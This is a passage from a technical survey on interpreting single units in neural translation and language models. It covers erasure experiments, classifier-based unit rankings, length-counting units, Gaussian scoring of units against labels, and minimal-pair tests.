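Erasing the top 50 of the 500 units in an English-Spanish model, as ranked by MaxCorr, MinCorr or regression, lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points. Erasing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 to 3. With SVCCA, removing only the top five directions lowered it by 15 points, but removing a direction can alter every unit, so this isn't necessarily a smaller change than erasing 50 units. Most of the top directions also relate to word identity, and a decoder will translate badly without information about which words it is translating.

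Dalvi and colleagues found an even larger contrast in their bidirectional models. Erasing the 50 units ranked highest by their cross-model score, about 2.5% of the total, lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while erasing the bottom 50 lowered it by 0.5.

They also tried two rankings that require only one model, ordering units by variance and by distance from the mean. Each shared at most four of its top 50 units with the cross-model ranking, and erasing units in either order damaged translation less. This helps rule out one explanation of the main result, that the cross-model ranking simply sorts units from most to least variable. It also means that a researcher who picks the units with the most colourful heat maps will mostly miss the ones on which translation depends.

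Erasure is a good test of the ranking as a whole but a poor test of any one unit. The loss of 15 to 20 points came from erasing 50 units together, and a few of them could account for most of it. Erasure also sets each unit to zero, which is unusual for a unit that normally stays near 0.6, so some of the loss may come from giving the decoder unusual inputs. Bau and colleagues erased units only after the encoder had finished, so their test measures what the decoder uses, and a unit that matters only while the encoder is still running would look unimportant.

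Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison on small GPT-2 models, using the random-mixture baseline. About 5% of feed-forward units had a close counterpart in another model, and setting these to zero changed the predictions substantially, most of all in the first layer. Nandan and colleagues also report that erasing all the other units changed the predictions very little. Taken literally, this means that a model could lose about 95% of its feed-forward units with little harm, which is surprising enough to need replication. Still, the result points in the same direction as the translation experiments.

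### Ranking units with labelled words

None of these rankings can be tailored to a particular property. To find the units most relevant to plural nouns, a researcher needs words labelled as plural nouns. Dalvi and colleagues' second method, linguistic correlation analysis, uses labels of this kind.

They labelled words with automatic taggers and trained a logistic classifier to predict each label from the unit activations *z*. Each label *l* has its own vector of weights θ, with one weight per unit:

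$$P(l \mid z) = \frac{\exp(\theta_l \cdot z)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(\theta_{l'} \cdot z)}$$

Training minimises the prediction error plus two penalties on the weights, a combination known as an elastic net:

$$-\sum_i \log P(l_i \mid z_i) + \lambda_1 \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

The first penalty, on the sum of the absolute weights, pushes the weights of unhelpful units towards zero. The second, on the sum of the squared weights, prevents an arbitrary choice between units with the same information. Suppose two units always take equal values and their weights must add up to 1. Putting all the weight on one unit or splitting it evenly gives the same predictions and the same absolute sum. The sum of squares is 1 with all the weight on one unit and 0.5 with an even split, so the classifier splits the weight and both units appear in the ranking.

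The classifier for English part of speech was 94.0% accurate without penalties and 93.4% accurate with both penalty strengths set to 0.00001, the value Dalvi and colleagues used throughout. Much stronger penalties drastically reduced its accuracy.

One method ranks the units for a single label by absolute weight. To rank them for a set of labels, it first takes the highest-weighted units that together make up a small share of each label's total absolute weight, then raises the share step by step and adds the new units to the list. For example, if a label's absolute weights are 5, 3, 1 and 1, the top unit makes up 50% of the total and the top two make up 80%. A unit that is important for only one label can therefore still rank near the top.

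The weights are informative only if the classifier has learned more from the activations than the identity of the word. Dalvi and colleagues compared it with a baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag, and unknown words the most frequent tag overall. The table shows accuracy for the translation models, including that of classifiers retrained on only the top or bottom 10% of units.

| Task | Most frequent tag | All units | Top 10% | Bottom 10% |
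|---|---|---|---|---|
| English part of speech | 91.6 | 93.5 | 89.1 | 80.6 |
| English semantic tags | 84.2 | 90.1 | 85.6 | 73.4 |
| German part of speech | 89.3 | 93.6 | 91.4 | 77.1 |
| German morphology | 83.7 | 87.3 | 79.3 | 75.4 |
| French part of speech | 92.8 | 93.2 | 88.4 | 72.1 |
| French morphology | 89.5 | 88.0 | 73.5 | 65.8 |

The classifier makes 23% fewer part-of-speech errors than the baseline for English, 40% fewer for German, and only about 6% fewer for French.

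The classifier for French morphology scores 88.0, below the baseline of 89.5. Yet Dalvi and colleagues write that their classifiers beat the baseline in every case except French part of speech in a language model. The published version has the same figures and the same sentence. The 88.0 also appears in their supplementary results, so either the baseline figure is a misprint or their claim is wrong. If the table is right, looking up each French word's usual tag works better than the classifier, and the ranking for French morphology is weak evidence about where the model stores grammar.

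The last two columns test the ranking. The top units always do better than the bottom ones, but for English part of speech the bottom 10% still reach 80.6%, so much of the information is also available outside the top units. Dalvi and colleagues also tested the original classifier without retraining it, setting the other 90% of units to zero. Accuracy on the same task was 69.8% with the top units and 15.8% with the bottom ones. This contrast is less informative because the bottom units were selected for having almost no weight in that classifier.

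### Word classes that need few units and many

The classifier's weights also roughly measure how widely the model spreads a property across its units. Dalvi and colleagues counted the units needed to reach 25% of a label's total weight. Nouns, verbs and adjectives, which are open classes (they readily gain new words), needed several dozen. The end-of-sentence mark, German postpositions and English question adverbs such as "when" and "where" needed fewer than ten. Among the semantic tags, months needed only a couple, while locations needed many.

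One explanation is that the model has dedicated units for small, closed classes. Another is that these classes are easier to classify. The classifier can recognise "when", "where", "why" and "how" from a few units that respond to those words, but it has to identify thousands of different nouns, many of them absent from its training data. The count also depends on the penalties, since a stronger second penalty spreads the weight over more units. This makes the order of the classes more reliable than the exact counts.

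Related labels share some units. Dalvi and colleagues found some units common to all forms of adjectives and others specific to comparatives or superlatives. In French, several units for the third-person singular and plural future corresponded to a single future-tense unit when the tags were coarser. They think this suggests that the model has learned a hierarchy of properties. However, comparatives are adjectives, so a classifier would probably reuse some units for both labels anyway.

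The same ranking suggests that translation models spread grammar more widely than language models do. Averaged over four tagging tasks, retraining on the top 10% of units instead of the bottom 10% raised accuracy by 12.8 points in translation models and 25.5 points in language models. Dalvi and colleagues caution that the difference could also arise because the translation encoders were bidirectional and the language models were not.

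Units that help a classifier are not necessarily the ones the translation model depends on, as later critics pointed out. When Dalvi and colleagues erased units in the order given by part-of-speech or semantic tags, BLEU fell less than with the cross-model order, but more than when they started from the bottom of the cross-model order. The two approaches do rank the same units highest for position.

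A researcher can also rank units using labelled words, without training a classifier. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) proposes MeanSelect, which scores a unit by how much its average activation on words with the property differs from its average on other words. The subtraction matters because some units have high activations on every word. The paper compares ranking methods by how many of their top 10 to 50 units they share. MeanSelect agreed well with other methods on three pretrained language models, but much less in the last layer. Methods can also agree because they share a bias, so agreement is weaker evidence than an erasure test.

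Rankings that use labels are limited to properties that someone thought to label. Bau and colleagues found the unit that responds to numbers only at the start of a sentence because they were plotting units near the top of the MaxCorr list. They point out that it would be hard to design a labelling task for that behaviour without already knowing about it.

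## Units that track sentence length

Older statistical translation systems favoured output that was too short, so engineers added a bonus for each word and tuned its size. These systems also tracked which source words they had translated, which made it clear when a sentence was finished. LSTM translators have neither mechanism, yet on average their output is almost exactly as long as a human translation. In *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length*, Shi, Knight and Yuret (2016) looked for the units responsible for this. They first plotted four units, then measured a thousand.

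### A network with four units

The first experiment uses an artificial task, copying strings of the letters a and b. Shi and colleagues trained a four-unit LSTM on 2,500 random strings of up to nine letters. The encoder reads each string backwards and passes its final state to the decoder, which must reproduce the string from that state. Because there were only four units, the researchers could plot the cell state of every one.

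Unit 1 tracks length. Its cell state falls by about 1 for each letter the encoder reads and rises by about 1 for each letter the decoder writes. For the string "ababbb", with every step rounded to exactly 1, it goes like this:

| | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter read | | b | b | b | a | b | a |
| Unit 1 after reading it | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 | −6 |
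| Letter written | | a | b | a | b | b | b |
| Unit 1 after writing it | −6 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

When unit 1 gets back to zero, the probability of the end symbol shoots up and the decoder stops.

Unit 2 holds the number of b's minus the number of a's, plus 1 if the string ends in a. Unit 3 holds the number of a's at the start of the string. Unit 4 is harder to label. It is positive if the string is all b's, apart from a possible final a. Otherwise, it varies with both the string's length and its surplus of b's.

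The network's mistakes support this account of unit 1. On new strings of up to 14 letters, it sometimes confused a and b but never got the length wrong, which makes sense if a separate unit tracks length. On much longer strings the length could be slightly off. For example, 28 b's came out as 27. Shi and colleagues attribute this to unit 1 not changing by exactly 1 with each letter.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose unit 1 falls by 0.98 for each b read and rises by 1 for each b written, and the decoder stops once the unit is within 0.5 of zero. Nine b's take the unit to −8.82. After eight written letters it is at −0.82, so the decoder correctly writes a ninth. Twenty-eight b's take it to −27.44. After 27 written letters it is at −0.44, and the decoder stops one letter early.

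This explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't give unit 1's values for that string. A string of 28 b's would also push unit 2 to about 28. Unit 2 could not have gone much above 9 in training, so such a high value might disturb the decoder as well.

### The English-French model

Shi and colleagues trained the full model, which has two LSTM layers of 1,000 units each, on 12,075,604 English-French sentence pairs. A heat map with 1,000 rows would be hard to read, so they used a regression instead. They ran test sentences through the encoder, recorded the cell states at 143,379 tokens, and looked for the weighted sum of cell states that best predicted how many tokens the encoder had read so far. The R² was 0.990 for the first layer and 0.981 for the second.

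They then searched the second layer for small sets of units that predict length well. R² values this close to 1 are hard to interpret, so the last column below shows them as a typical error, assuming the token counts have a standard deviation of 10.

| Second-layer units | R² | Typical error in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 109 | 0.894 | 3.3 |
| 109 and 334 | 0.936 | 2.5 |
| 109, 334, 442 and 53 | 0.947 | 2.3 |
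| Best seven found | 0.955 | 2.1 |
| All 1,000 | 0.981 | 1.4 |

No unit is as exact as unit 1 in the small network. Unit 109 is typically off by about three tokens, so it is too imprecise to determine on its own when a sentence ends.

The ten units with the highest individual scores have a joint R² of 0.947, no better than the four in the table, so their information about length must largely overlap. In the first layer, the ten best individual units reach only 0.868, while ten units chosen for their joint score reach 0.969. A researcher who plotted only the best individual units would therefore miss much of the first layer's information about length.

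All these figures describe the encoder. For the decoder, Shi and colleagues plot unit 109, unit 334 and the log probability of the end symbol for a single sentence. The values of both units fall as the model reads the English and rise again as it writes the French, along similar but not identical paths. The probability of the end symbol rises abruptly, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ to 0.998.

These units change gradually but accompany an abrupt rise, possibly because the output layer takes the hidden state as input rather than the cell state. As with the earlier counting unit, the hidden state barely changes while the count is far from zero, so a steady counter would give the output layer a signal only in the last few words. Shi and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and other units certainly contribute.

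### What the correlation leaves open

Any unit that drifts steadily in one direction through a sentence will correlate with the number of tokens read. For example, if a unit counted only certain kinds of word, which occurred at random and made up two thirds of the text, its R² with the total word count would be 0.89 in sentences of 25 words, almost the same as unit 109's. Unit 109 could therefore be counting content words, or tracking something else that accumulates through a sentence. The same doubt applies to the position units that Bau and colleagues found by comparing models, since an encoder's position in a sentence equals the length it has read so far.

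The decoder also can't simply match the number of English tokens, because the French side of the training data has about 15% more tokens than the English side. If a unit fell by 1 for each English token and rose by 1 for each French token, it would return to zero about four tokens too early on a typical 25-token English sentence. Either the steps must differ between the two languages or other units must correct the count. The plot of one sentence can't show which, or whether the units adjust when a sentence needs an unusually long translation.

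Most importantly, Shi and colleagues didn't alter any unit. If unit 109 controls length, lowering its cell state by 5 just before decoding should add several words to the translation. If the unit only reflects a count held elsewhere, the length should hardly change.

According to the paper's abstract, "a collection of hidden units learns to explicitly implement this functionality". The evidence for this is good in the four-unit network but much weaker in the full model. The body of the paper is more careful, stating that units 109 and 334 "do not form a simple switch that controls length" and describing them as features that contribute to the decision to end the sentence. Even "contribute" is a causal claim, which only an intervention could confirm.

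Later papers describe the result differently. Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, write that the earlier work showed how an individual unit counts source words and then target words. Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, write that the same work failed to find single units related to length. The first description fits the small network, and the second is closer to what was found in the full network.

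Moon and colleagues carried out the missing intervention in language models asked to shorten a sentence. In Llama-2-13B-Chat, they used the output of the second layer's attention to predict how many tokens the model had written. All 5,120 units together predicted this almost perfectly. The best single unit had an R² of 0.38 when the prompt stated the desired length in detail, and only 0.11 when the prompt didn't mention length. They then multiplied the most predictive units by a constant at every output token. In one example, the normal summary had 7 words. Multiplying the ten most predictive units by 10 shortened it to 6 words, and multiplying them by −10 lengthened it to 19. Doing the same to the ten least predictive units left the summary unchanged.

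With the detailed prompt, changing just the most predictive unit altered the length fairly consistently. That unit's R² was well below unit 109's, so the strength of a unit's correlation with length is a poor guide to its effect on length. The method also failed in models with grouped-query attention, a form of attention that needs fewer computing resources, unless Moon and colleagues first fine-tuned them on the task. A similar intervention on unit 109 therefore might or might not have changed the length.

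### Counting in other recurrent networks

There is better evidence that LSTMs in general learn to count. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, trained ten-unit networks to recognise strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, with up to 100 of each. The LSTM classified strings correctly up to 256 of each. Beyond that, it began to reject correct strings and accept those with one b too many. A plot of its cell states on a much longer string clearly shows a counting unit. Weiss and colleagues found that the gates didn't open fully, so the unit might rise by 0.99 for each a and fall by only 0.98 for each b. Shi and colleagues suggested the same kind of error for the string of 28 b's.

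Weiss and colleagues also tested the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM with no separate cell state. At each token, the GRU's state becomes a weighted average of the old state and a new value between −1 and 1, so it stays within that range and cannot count without limit. At 39 of each letter, well inside its training range, the GRU was already accepting strings with an extra b, and its plots show no clear counter.

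GRUs can also store the letters of a string in a form that plots of single units would miss. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained GRUs to repeat up to nine random tokens. In networks with 1,024 units, each position in the sequence had its own set of directions, and the researchers could swap the token at one position by changing only that position's directions. This never worked in networks with 48 units, where the tokens shared the same directions and differed in magnitude according to their position. Edits based on these magnitudes succeeded 83% of the time. A heat map of such a network would have no row for a particular token, such as the third.

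In *LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data*, Liu, Levy and colleagues (2018) applied the regression from the translation work to LSTMs trained on real text. Their 100-unit network read 300 tokens of English and had to recall the middle one. The whole cell state predicted the number of tokens read with an R² of 0.998, and the best single unit, number 77, had an R² of 0.919. On the input they plot, this unit's activation rises steadily until the middle token and then drops to nearly zero.

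That drop is better evidence of counting than the correlation, because a drifting unit would not be expected to reset at the one token the network has to store. A unit that climbs for half the sequence and stays at zero for the rest would have an R² of only about 0.2 over all 300 tokens, so the reported value may cover only the climb, or the plotted input may be unusual.

If translation models track length to predict where a sentence ends, models trained without an end symbol should track it less. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*. In LSTMs trained on strings of brackets, removing the end symbol made the hidden states vary less with position, though some tracking remained. Their German-English results were inconclusive. Removing the end symbol had no consistent effect on BLEU for sentences longer than those in training, and a plot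 of the two main directions in the hidden states was uninformative because those directions covered only 3% of the variance.

### Why translations can still come out too short

The length of a translation depends partly on the search procedure, so counting units alone do not guarantee the right length. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote a search that always finds the translation with the highest probability under the model. For 51.8% of their English-German test sentences, this was an empty translation, containing only the end symbol. The figure was 47.7% for an LSTM. Ordinary beam search with ten partial translations produced no empty output and got the average length right, because it discarded the empty translation early.

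Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, give an example with a sentence about British rowers. The end symbol, which would have produced an empty translation, was only the 622nd most likely first token, so a narrow search would have discarded it. But a translation's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and by the third token the correct translation was less probable than the empty one.

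Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) examined why training doesn't remove this preference, even though the training data contains no empty translations. One cause is label smoothing, a common technique that trains a model to give the correct token a probability such as 0.9 instead of 1. The small reduction in probability at each token compounds over a sentence. In their German-English transformer with label smoothing, a typical 20-word translation had a probability of about 1 in 27,000, while the empty translation had about 1 in 12,000. Without smoothing, the full translation was more likely, at about 1 in 3,000 compared with 1 in 7,600 for the empty one.

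The other cause is that every sentence ends with the same symbol, whatever its length. The model has to make this symbol very likely at many different positions, and some of that probability spreads to the first position, where the symbol never occurs in training. Shi, Xiao and Knight gave each length its own end symbol, and the share of empty German-English translations under a very wide beam fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. The output was still only 74% as long as the reference translations.

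A counting unit can therefore work well in a model that prefers empty output. The unit's function is to keep the end symbol unlikely until enough words are written, and a probability of 1 in 12,000 at the first token seems low enough. On a linear probability axis, that value would be indistinguishable from zero. With separate end symbols, the probability fell to about 1 in 20 trillion, but only a logarithmic axis would show the difference.

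## Reading a heat map and testing it on labelled text

Shi and colleagues could check unit 109 against sentence length because a program can count tokens. Most readings concern properties that are harder to count, such as tense or the start of a noun phrase, so the researcher needs text with the property marked on every word. The researcher first writes the impression from the plot as a rule and notes any words in the plot that break it. The researcher then labels new text, scores the unit on it, and compares that score with those of the second-best unit and of simpler rules. Bau and colleagues did much of this for encoder units in their LSTM translators, labelling the text with the automatic tagger spaCy.

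### From a plot to a rule

In one English-Arabic model, a unit responds to "2015" in "7439th meeting, held on 11 May 2015". It also responds to "7439th" and, in another sentence, to the time "10.15", so "responds to tokens with four digits" describes it better than "responds to years". Bau and colleagues call the unit an approximate year detector.

A precise rule also helps the researcher choose new text to test it on. United Nations documents contain many phrases like "resolution 1970 (2011)", where 1970 is a serial number and 2011 is a year. A unit that detects digits should respond to both numbers, while one that detects years should respond only to 2011. The labels need checking by hand, because a tagger could easily mark 1970 as a date, which would lower the score of a unit that correctly ignored it.

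Standard taggers have no label that matches the pattern of the unit that responds to numbers only at the start of a sentence, but a short program can label each number that begins a sentence. Writing the program also shows a problem with interpreting the unit as a detector of list items. The sentence that begins "7439th meeting" opens with a number but isn't a list item, so the fresh text should include many sentences like it.

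### Turning activations into predictions

An activation is a number, while a label such as "inside brackets" is a yes or a no. To get from one to the other, Bau and colleagues use a Gaussian model, which describes the activations in each class by a bell curve. They take the mean and variance of the unit's activations on tokens inside brackets, and do the same for tokens outside. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a token with activation *x* is inside:

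$$P(\text{in} \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{in}}\, N(x;\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\pi_{\text{in}}\, N(x;\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2) + \pi_{\text{out}}\, N(x;\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

Here π is the share of tokens in a class, and *N* is the height of that class's bell curve at *x*:

$$N(x;\, \mu, \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-(x-\mu)^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

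(The π in this second formula is the usual 3.14.) The model predicts "inside" when the probability is above one half.

Suppose a unit's activations have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2 inside brackets, and a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 outside. At an activation of 0.4, the normal curve for "inside" has a height of 1.21 and the curve for "outside" has a height of 0.33. If the two classes were equally common, the probability of "inside" would be 1.21/(1.21 + 0.33), or 0.78. But if only 5% of tokens are inside brackets, the heights must be multiplied by 0.05 and 0.95, which lowers the probability to 0.16 and changes the prediction to "outside".

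*Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) uses the same kind of model and includes the class shares. Bau and colleagues describe how they estimate the means and variances but don't mention the shares. Including the shares can change a unit's score a good deal. The table applies the example to 10,000 tokens, 500 of them inside brackets.

| Way of predicting | Activation needed | Tokens flagged | Correctly flagged | F1 | Accuracy |
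|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.29 | 1,413 | 471 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| True shares | 0.58 | 387 | 273 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Cut-off with the best F1 | 0.50 | 562 | 346 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Never predict "inside" | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |

The last row shows why accuracy is a poor measure for a rare property. A rule that ignores the unit is 95% accurate, which is higher than the accuracy in the first row. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found a similar problem in Latin, where their classifier averaged slightly over 65% accuracy, but always guessing the most common value gives 65%.

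*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) lists the area under the ROC curve as one way to score a unit. This measure doesn't require a cut-off. Here, it is the probability that a random token inside brackets has a higher activation than a random token outside. The invented unit scores 0.97, but even at the best cut-off for F1, 216 of the 562 flagged tokens are outside brackets, because tokens outside are so much more common. The area is fine for comparing units on the same property, but F1 gives a better idea of how the unit would do as a detector.

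The Gaussian model can also handle properties with more than two values. For noun phrases, Bau and colleagues distinguish the first word, the later words and everything outside the phrase. If a unit's activation is positive on first words, negative on later ones and near zero outside, the three curves divide the scale into three bands, whereas a single cut-off would merge two of the classes.

### Brackets and noun phrases

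The next table gives the published scores for the best unit in each of the 15 translation models. For brackets, which here include parentheses and quotation marks, the F1 of the second-best unit follows in parentheses. For noun phrases, the score is accuracy over the three classes.

| Target language | Brackets, F1 in models 1, 2 and 3 | Noun phrases, accuracy in models 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
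| Spanish | 0.66 (0.23), 0.69 (0.21), 0.56 (0.22) | 0.78, 0.76, 0.72 |
| French | 0.51 (0.24), 0.58 (0.25), 0.35 (0.33) | 0.76, 0.74, 0.75 |
| Arabic | 0.45 (0.41), 0.75 (0.26), 0.76 (0.29) | 0.71, 0.76, 0.70 |
| Russian | 0.74 (0.23), 0.81 (0.15), 0.74 (0.35) | 0.66, 0.67, 0.66 |
| Chinese | 0.68 (0.53), 0.75 (0.49), 0.53 (0.31) | 0.64, 0.65, 0.67 |

In ten of the models, the best bracket unit scores at least twice as high as the runner-up, so much of the bracket information found in single units is concentrated in that one. When the runner-up is close, as in the first Chinese model, it may duplicate the best unit, or each may follow part of the property. Fitting the Gaussian model to both units together would help to distinguish these cases, since a complementary unit adds much more than a duplicate. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues designed their method to score sets of units in this way.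 In BERT, they found that two units together largely separate English past from present tense. Across many properties and 36 languages, they needed an average of 35 of the 768 units to capture a reasonable amount of the information.

The bracket scores differ from those in the 2018 preprint by Bau and colleagues, which range from 0.37 to 0.76. For the second English-French model, for example, the top two scores fell from 0.61 and 0.35 in the preprint to 0.58 and 0.25 in the published version. The explained variances for individual units are almost identical in the two versions, so presumably the models are the same and only the scoring changed. The top-scoring unit changed in only two models, the ones whose top two scores were within 0.02 of each other in the preprint, which suggests that a unit's rank as the best detector is less reliable when its lead is small.

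A unit with a moderate F1 can also have a simple pattern of activation. Suppose half the labelled tokens are inside parentheses and half inside quotation marks, and a unit is active on every token in parentheses and on no others. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. A noisy unit that responds to both kinds could have the same F1, but scoring the two kinds separately would distinguish them. Another useful test would be to replace the parentheses around a phrase with commas. Parentheses in UN documents often contain years and abbreviations, and a unit that responded to those would stay active after the change.

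The noun-phrase scores are harder to judge because Bau and colleagues give no baseline, and an accuracy of 0.64 might be little better than always guessing the most common class. A simple rule can also do well on some text. Suppose it marks "the" as the start of a noun phrase, the next word as a later word of the phrase, and everything else as outside. It labels all eight words correctly in "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities", but only three of nine in "efficient information technology support to the Regional Service Centre". Bau and colleagues plot a unit on this second phrase and find it positive on the first word of a noun phrase and negative on the words that follow. Phrases without "the", or with several words after it, are therefore better tests.

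Accuracy also varies with the target language. Every model that translates into Spanish, French or Arabic scores at least 0.70, while those that translate into Russian or Chinese score at most 0.67. Only the first three languages have a definite article. The encoders may differ because a decoder that has to place articles would benefit from information about where a noun phrase starts, although the languages differ in many other ways too. This explanation would fit with the finding in *The Lazy Encoder* (Bisazza and Tump, 2018) that translation encoders captured the features marked by word endings only in context, and only as far as they transferred directly to the target words.

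### Tense

The English-Arabic tense unit has an F1 of 0.66 in the published paper and 0.56 in the preprint. Bau and colleagues plot its activation on the first five test sentences, where it tends to be positive on "recognizes", "recalls" and "commemorate", and negative on "published", "disbursed" and "held". They note that "held" has no "-ed" ending, so the unit can't be relying on that alone, and they take this as a sign that it captures context as well as spelling. However, "held" is common in UN documents, so the model could have learned the word's tense without context.

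The exceptions are more informative. The unit is weakly positive on the nouns "videos" and "punishments", probably because their "-s" resembles the ending of a verb like "recalls". It is also positive on the noun "Spreads" in the phrase "Spreads between sovereign bonds". That mistake is more understandable, since "Spreads" is the first word of the sentence and an encoder reading from left to right has no earlier words to use as context.

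Of the six verbs in the test sentences, only "disbursed" is in the simple past tense. "Published" follows "has", and "held" appears in phrases like "discussion held on 21 October", so both are participles. "Commemorate" follows "to", so it is an infinitive, not a present tense. The plot therefore fits "negative on participles and past forms, positive on other verb forms" at least as well as "past against present". Scoring each verb form separately would show which description is better.

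In seven of the other 14 translation models, the unit that correlates most strongly with this one is also the model's best tense detector, with an F1 between 0.46 and 0.62. In two of the three auto-encoders, the matched unit has an F1 of 0. Bau and colleagues conclude, mainly from the weak correlations with the auto-encoders, that tense doesn't emerge in a model that only learns to copy.

The third auto-encoder doesn't fit this conclusion, because its matched unit has an F1 of 0.51 and is that model's best tense detector. The two scores of 0 are also weaker evidence than they look, because those units rank 471st and 319th in their models for predicting tense and don't show how well the best units do. Comparing the best tense unit in each auto-encoder with the best in each translation model would be a more direct test.

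### When the word alone explains the activation

Unit 120, which detects plural nouns, has the highest F1 in the catalogue of units for one English-Spanish model, at 0.85 (0.87 in the preprint). The identity of the current word explains 84% of the variance in its activation, and 80% of the variance for unit 269, which separates English nouns by the gender of their Spanish translations. Such units behave almost like lookup tables, with a fairly fixed value for each word. They might still encode the grammatical property itself, or just a list of words that happen to share it.

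Explained variance can't distinguish between these possibilities. "Islands" is plural wherever it occurs, so even a perfect plural detector would have nearly all its variance explained by word identity. The high figure means only that ordinary text is a poor test of the reading, because the same word almost never appears both with and without the property.

Spelling is another possibility, because English words ending in "-s" are often plural nouns. Two of the test sentences, one about UNICEF's cash assistance and the one that begins "31 . Recognizes", contain seven plural nouns, all ending in "-s". Five other tokens also end in "-s": "Recognizes", "recalls", "its", "this" and the possessive "'s". The rule "ends in -s" has an F1 of 0.74 on these sentences, or 0.88 if it excludes "its", "this" and "'s". Two sentences are far too few for a comparison with unit 120, but they show that 0.85 is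 not impressive until the researcher has scored the spelling rule on the same text.

Unit 269 is stranger because it responds to grammatical gender, which English nouns don't have. It is very positive on "islands", "activities" and "measures", whose Spanish translations are feminine, and very negative on "states", "principles" and "aspects", whose translations are masculine. The encoder never receives Spanish text, so it must have learned the difference through the decoder's errors during training. It has to memorise most of these genders, since the spelling of "island" doesn't show that "isla" is feminine. But English nouns ending in "-tion" usually correspond to feminine Spanish nouns ending in "-ción", and the models could learn that pattern because they build their word vectors from characters.

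A low figure is often a better sign that a unit uses context. Word identity explains 31% of the variance of unit 232, the bracket unit, and 30% for unit 221, the best noun-phrase unit. For unit 49, which is active for several words after "and" or "or", word identity explains 6.1% and position explains 11%. Even these small figures may be partly an artefact. A word that occurs only once has no variance of its own, so word identity appears to explain its activation completely. If a unit's values were random, word identity would still appear to explain a share of the variance roughly equal to the number of distinct words divided by the number of tokens, or 6% for 6,000 distinct words in a text of 100,000 tokens. The lowest word-identity figures in the catalogue are about 6%, so they may mean there is no relationship at all.

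Explained variance can also miss a property that combines two others. Suppose one token in 25 is the first in its sentence, one in 25 is a number, and the two properties are independent. A unit is −1 on numbers at the start of a sentence and 0 everywhere else. Being first explains only about 4% of the unit's variance, and so does being a number, but the combination of the two explains all of it. A researcher who checked the two properties separately would probably discard the unit.

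### Separating grammar from a word list

To tell the possible explanations apart, the researcher needs words for which they predict different activations. The table shows what each explanation would predict for a unit whose activation is high on plural nouns.

| Test | List of known words | "-s" ending | Plural noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| "islands" | high | high | high |
| "children" | high | low | high |
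| "the blickets", an invented noun | no clear prediction | high | high |
| "it supports" | low | high | low |
| "this series" and "these series" | same value | same value | higher after "these" |

The first row is the kind of example that fills most test sets, but it doesn't help distinguish between explanations of a neuron's behaviour. Invented words can distinguish a word list from a more general rule, but only if they are missing from the translation model's own training data. Leaving them out when fitting the Gaussian curves isn't enough, because a network trained on 500,000 sentences can memorise a vocabulary, which the curves' two means and two variances can't.

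Ambiguous forms are a stronger test, because the spelling stays the same while the property changes. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues give the example of "make", which is singular in "I make" and plural in "They make". The researcher can put such words into minimal pairs, pairs of sentences that differ as little as possible apart from the property. For the tense unit, one pair might be "Yesterday they put the report on the table" and "Every day they put the report on the table". The clue to the tense has to come before the verb if the encoder reads from left to right.

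The useful measure is the average difference in activation on the shared word across many pairs, compared with the difference between ordinary words. For example, if the tense unit averages 0.4 on clearly present verbs and −0.4 on clearly past ones, the gap is 0.8. If its activation on verbs such as "put", "set" and "cut" differs by 0.7 between present and past contexts, most of the response depends on context. If the difference is 0.1, the unit mostly responds to the form of the word, even if its F1 on ordinary text is excellent.

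Minimal pairs can also mislead. The unit might be responding to "yesterday", with that response persisting until "put". Checking the unit's activation at "they", which comes in between, would reveal this, because a lingering response should show up there too. Using several kinds of clue, such as "last week" and "in 2015", also helps.

Some English words are useful for testing the gender unit because their translation can be masculine or feminine, depending on the meaning. "Party" usually becomes the feminine "parte" when it means a party to an agreement, and the masculine "partido" when it means a political party. A unit that stored one gender for each English word would have much the same value in "the interested party" and "the political party". If the value changed sign, the unit would be following the intended translation. Bau and colleagues did not run tests of this kind, but they did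 alter the tense, number and gender units to see the effect on the translation.

### Letting the unit suggest its own label

All these tests need an initial interpretation of what a unit responds to. Two other methods find one automatically by collecting the text that activates the unit most and searching it for common features.

In *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, Na, Choe and colleagues (2019) apply the first to ByteNet, a translation model that reads characters through layers of convolutional filters. Its encoder has 15 layers of 1,024 units. For each unit, they average the activation over every position in a sentence and take the ten training sentences with the highest averages. A parser splits these sentences into phrases and words, and another program splits the words into meaningful parts such as "ball" and "s". Each fragment is a candidate label.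 They repeat each candidate until it fills a sentence of average length, as in "the ball the ball the ball", and record the unit's average activation on the result. The three candidates with the highest values become the unit's labels.

In the last encoder layer, one unit activated for "what", "who" and "where", and another for "sure", "know" and "aware". These groups are sensible, and nobody had to specify them in advance.

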